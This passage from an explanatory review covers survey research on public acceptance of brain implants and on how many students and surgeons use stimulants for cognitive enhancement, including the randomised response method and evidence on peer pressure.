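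The answers also varied greatly with the purpose of the implant. About 78% would consider having one if they were completely paralysed, but only 13% would to improve their memory or attention, and 11% to treat depression. About 52% would consider surgery for dementia, which also affects the mind, so the severity of an illness and whether other treatments exist probably explain more of the pattern than people's wish to protect their moods as part of who they are.

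Many of these people were judging a technology that was new to them. About 65% of the British participants had never heard of BCIs. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (2026), only 30% of 1,142 respondents were familiar with them, and in Pew's survey 37% had heard at least a little about brain chips. Opinions formed while reading a questionnaire may change once people know someone with an implant.

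Open questions give a better idea of why people refuse. In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) asked 197 people whether they would use various methods to improve their thinking, and why. Of these, 152 (77%) rejected a brain-machine interface. Smaller majorities rejected drugs (58%) and electrical stimulation (51%), whereas 90% would accept memory training. Of the 368 explanations people gave for refusing an interface, drugs or stimulation, 45% mentioned health and 35% mentioned safety, a category that included losing control and what would happen to their data.

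Authenticity came up in only 8% of the refusals, although it was the main worry in the work by Riis and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Grinschgl and colleagues asked only about mental abilities, most of which people consider less fundamental than kindness or mood. Their participants also meant something different by authenticity. One said that success with enhancement would not feel like having "made it", which is a concern about deserving credit rather than about becoming someone else.

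Another participant refused enhancement but said they would probably change their mind if most other people used it, "just so as not to be left behind". They would then be doing what Mira does when she takes the pill to compete with Omar. A yes-or-no survey would record this participant only as opposed.

People who discussed attention-measuring headbands in *Self-monitoring of health* (2025) had similarly mixed feelings. Several were curious to try one, especially if it made them more productive, but many feared constant surveillance and unintended changes in their behaviour. One man would welcome help with concentration but objected to schools using the device to keep pupils focused all the time and punish them for looking away. His objection depended on who controlled the device, so a single approval figure for the headbands would have misrepresented his view.

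### How many people already take something

Stimulants are the one enhancement that many healthy people have had the chance to take, but people may hide illegal drug use even on an anonymous form. In *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement*, Franke, Bagusat and colleagues (2013) therefore questioned German-speaking surgeons with both a plain anonymous questionnaire and randomised response, a method that uses chance to hide each person's answer.

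Each surgeon thought of a birthday, such as their mother's. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question, whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they had ever taken prescription or illegal drugs without medical need to improve their thinking. They ticked yes or no, and only they knew which question they had answered. The researchers could still estimate the share of users, π, from the formula

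π = (a − (1 − p)q) / p

where a is the share of all surgeons who ticked yes, p is the chance of getting the drug question (about 67%), and q is the chance that the true answer to the harmless question is yes (about 50%). Of 1,105 surgeons, 328 ticked yes. About 363 should have had the harmless question, and about 180 of those should have answered yes. That leaves about 148 yeses among the other 742, or 19.9%, more than twice the 8.9% who admitted it on the plain questionnaire.

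The higher figure is not necessarily correct, because the method works only if people follow the instructions. If nobody had ever taken a drug but one surgeon in ten ignored the birthday rule and ticked a box at random, the formula would still give a rate of about 5%. Chance also makes the estimates less precise. As the table shows, *Physical and cognitive doping in university students* reported different estimates from two versions of the method, each with a wide margin of error.

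Survey wording also matters. Dietz, Iberl and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence Estimates for Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in Austrian University Students*, randomly gave 2,284 students one of two forms. Both asked about substances that people can get from a pharmacy, a doctor or the black market, but only one listed caffeine tablets among the examples.

| Who answered | How researchers asked | Estimated users (95% confidence interval) |
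|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, ever | Plain anonymous questionnaire | 8.9% |
| Surgeons, ever | Birthday method | 19.9% (15.9–23.9%) |
| Austrian students, past year | Birthday method, caffeine tablets listed | 14.9% (11.1–18.7%) |
| Austrian students, past year | Birthday method, caffeine tablets not listed | 9.0% (5.4–12.6%) |
| 1,243 students, past year | One-in-three chance of the drug question | 22.5% (11.0–34.1%) |
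| 1,243 students, past year | Two-in-three chance of the drug question | 18.0% (12.5–23.5%) |

Even when a question isn't sensitive, a survey figure can mislead because of how it defines use. *What Drives the Non-Medical Use of Stimulants Among College Students?* (2025) reports that 22% of the Israeli undergraduates surveyed used stimulants. Only 17% of those users, or about 4% of all the students, lacked a prescription.

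### Do users feel pushed?

Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, reviewed 40 studies and found that the public's worries largely match those of academics, with coercion among the most frequent. Maier, Liakoni and colleagues (2015), in *Swiss University Students’ Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement*, surveyed 3,056 students, about a tenth of the 29,282 they invited. Of those who took part, 48% thought that unregulated access to cognitive-enhancing drugs would increase the pressure to use them, and 80% rejected their use in a competitive setting. Students with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

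In two earlier surveys that Maier and colleagues cite, Swiss students also reported peer pressure to use drugs for studying. But students can feel pressure and still refuse, so these answers do not show how many took a drug because of it.

When researchers ask users why they take stimulants, the answer options are often too broad to reveal pressure. In most of the surveys reviewed in *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement* (2021), between 50% and 89% of college students who used stimulants gave academic reasons, which could include competing with classmates, fear of failing, or enjoyment of the subject. *Prescribing Practices, Motivations, and Behaviors Contributing to Prescription Stimulant Misuse* (2026) lists concentration, exam results and staying awake among American medical students' reasons, but has no separate category for competition or pressure. Of 256 students who were not taking stimulants,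 51 said someone had offered them one, which shows that the drugs are easy to get but doesn't show that anyone pressed the students to take them.

Interviews distinguish these motives better, though they can't show how common each one is. A student in *Life context of pharmacological academic performance enhancement among university students* (2014) wanted to be better than the others and end up with a well-paid job. A British student in *Developing expertise, customising sleep, enhancing study practices* (2019) blamed the university for setting exams so close together that "you feel like you've got to do it". The first student, who is competing with classmates, might need the drug less if fewer of them used it. Spacing out the exams would help the second student more than a ban would.

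Studies that compare people's stress with their drug use find a modest link. Among the surgeons Franke and colleagues surveyed, each extra point of pressure at work, on a scale from 0 to 5, went with roughly 30% higher odds of having used drugs to improve thinking or mood, but the result was barely statistically significant. In *The Use of Prescription Drugs, Recreational Drugs, and “Soft Enhancers”* (2015), 58% of Swiss secondary pupils who felt more pressure at school had used a drug or "soft enhancer" to improve their thinking, compared with 50% of those who felt little or none. Pressure may lead people to take these substances, but the link may also arise because people who are open about stress are more open about drug use.

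*Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use* (2014) reports an experiment that tested what influences willingness to take a drug. Researchers described hypothetical drugs to 2,877 German students and varied the price, the benefits, the side effects and how other people behaved. 65% firmly refused whatever the description. Among the students as a whole, willingness rose when many of their peers used the drug and fell when the people around them strongly disapproved.

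The students may have wanted to keep up with their peers, or they may have concluded that a drug so many others took was probably safe. Asking whether they would take it doesn't show which explanation is right, because Mira and an enthusiastic user would both say yes. It would be better to ask whether they would support a rule that stopped everyone in the competition, themselves included, from taking it. Mira would support the rule, because she takes the pill only to avoid falling behind Omar, while someone who valued clearer thinking for its own sake would have a reason to object.
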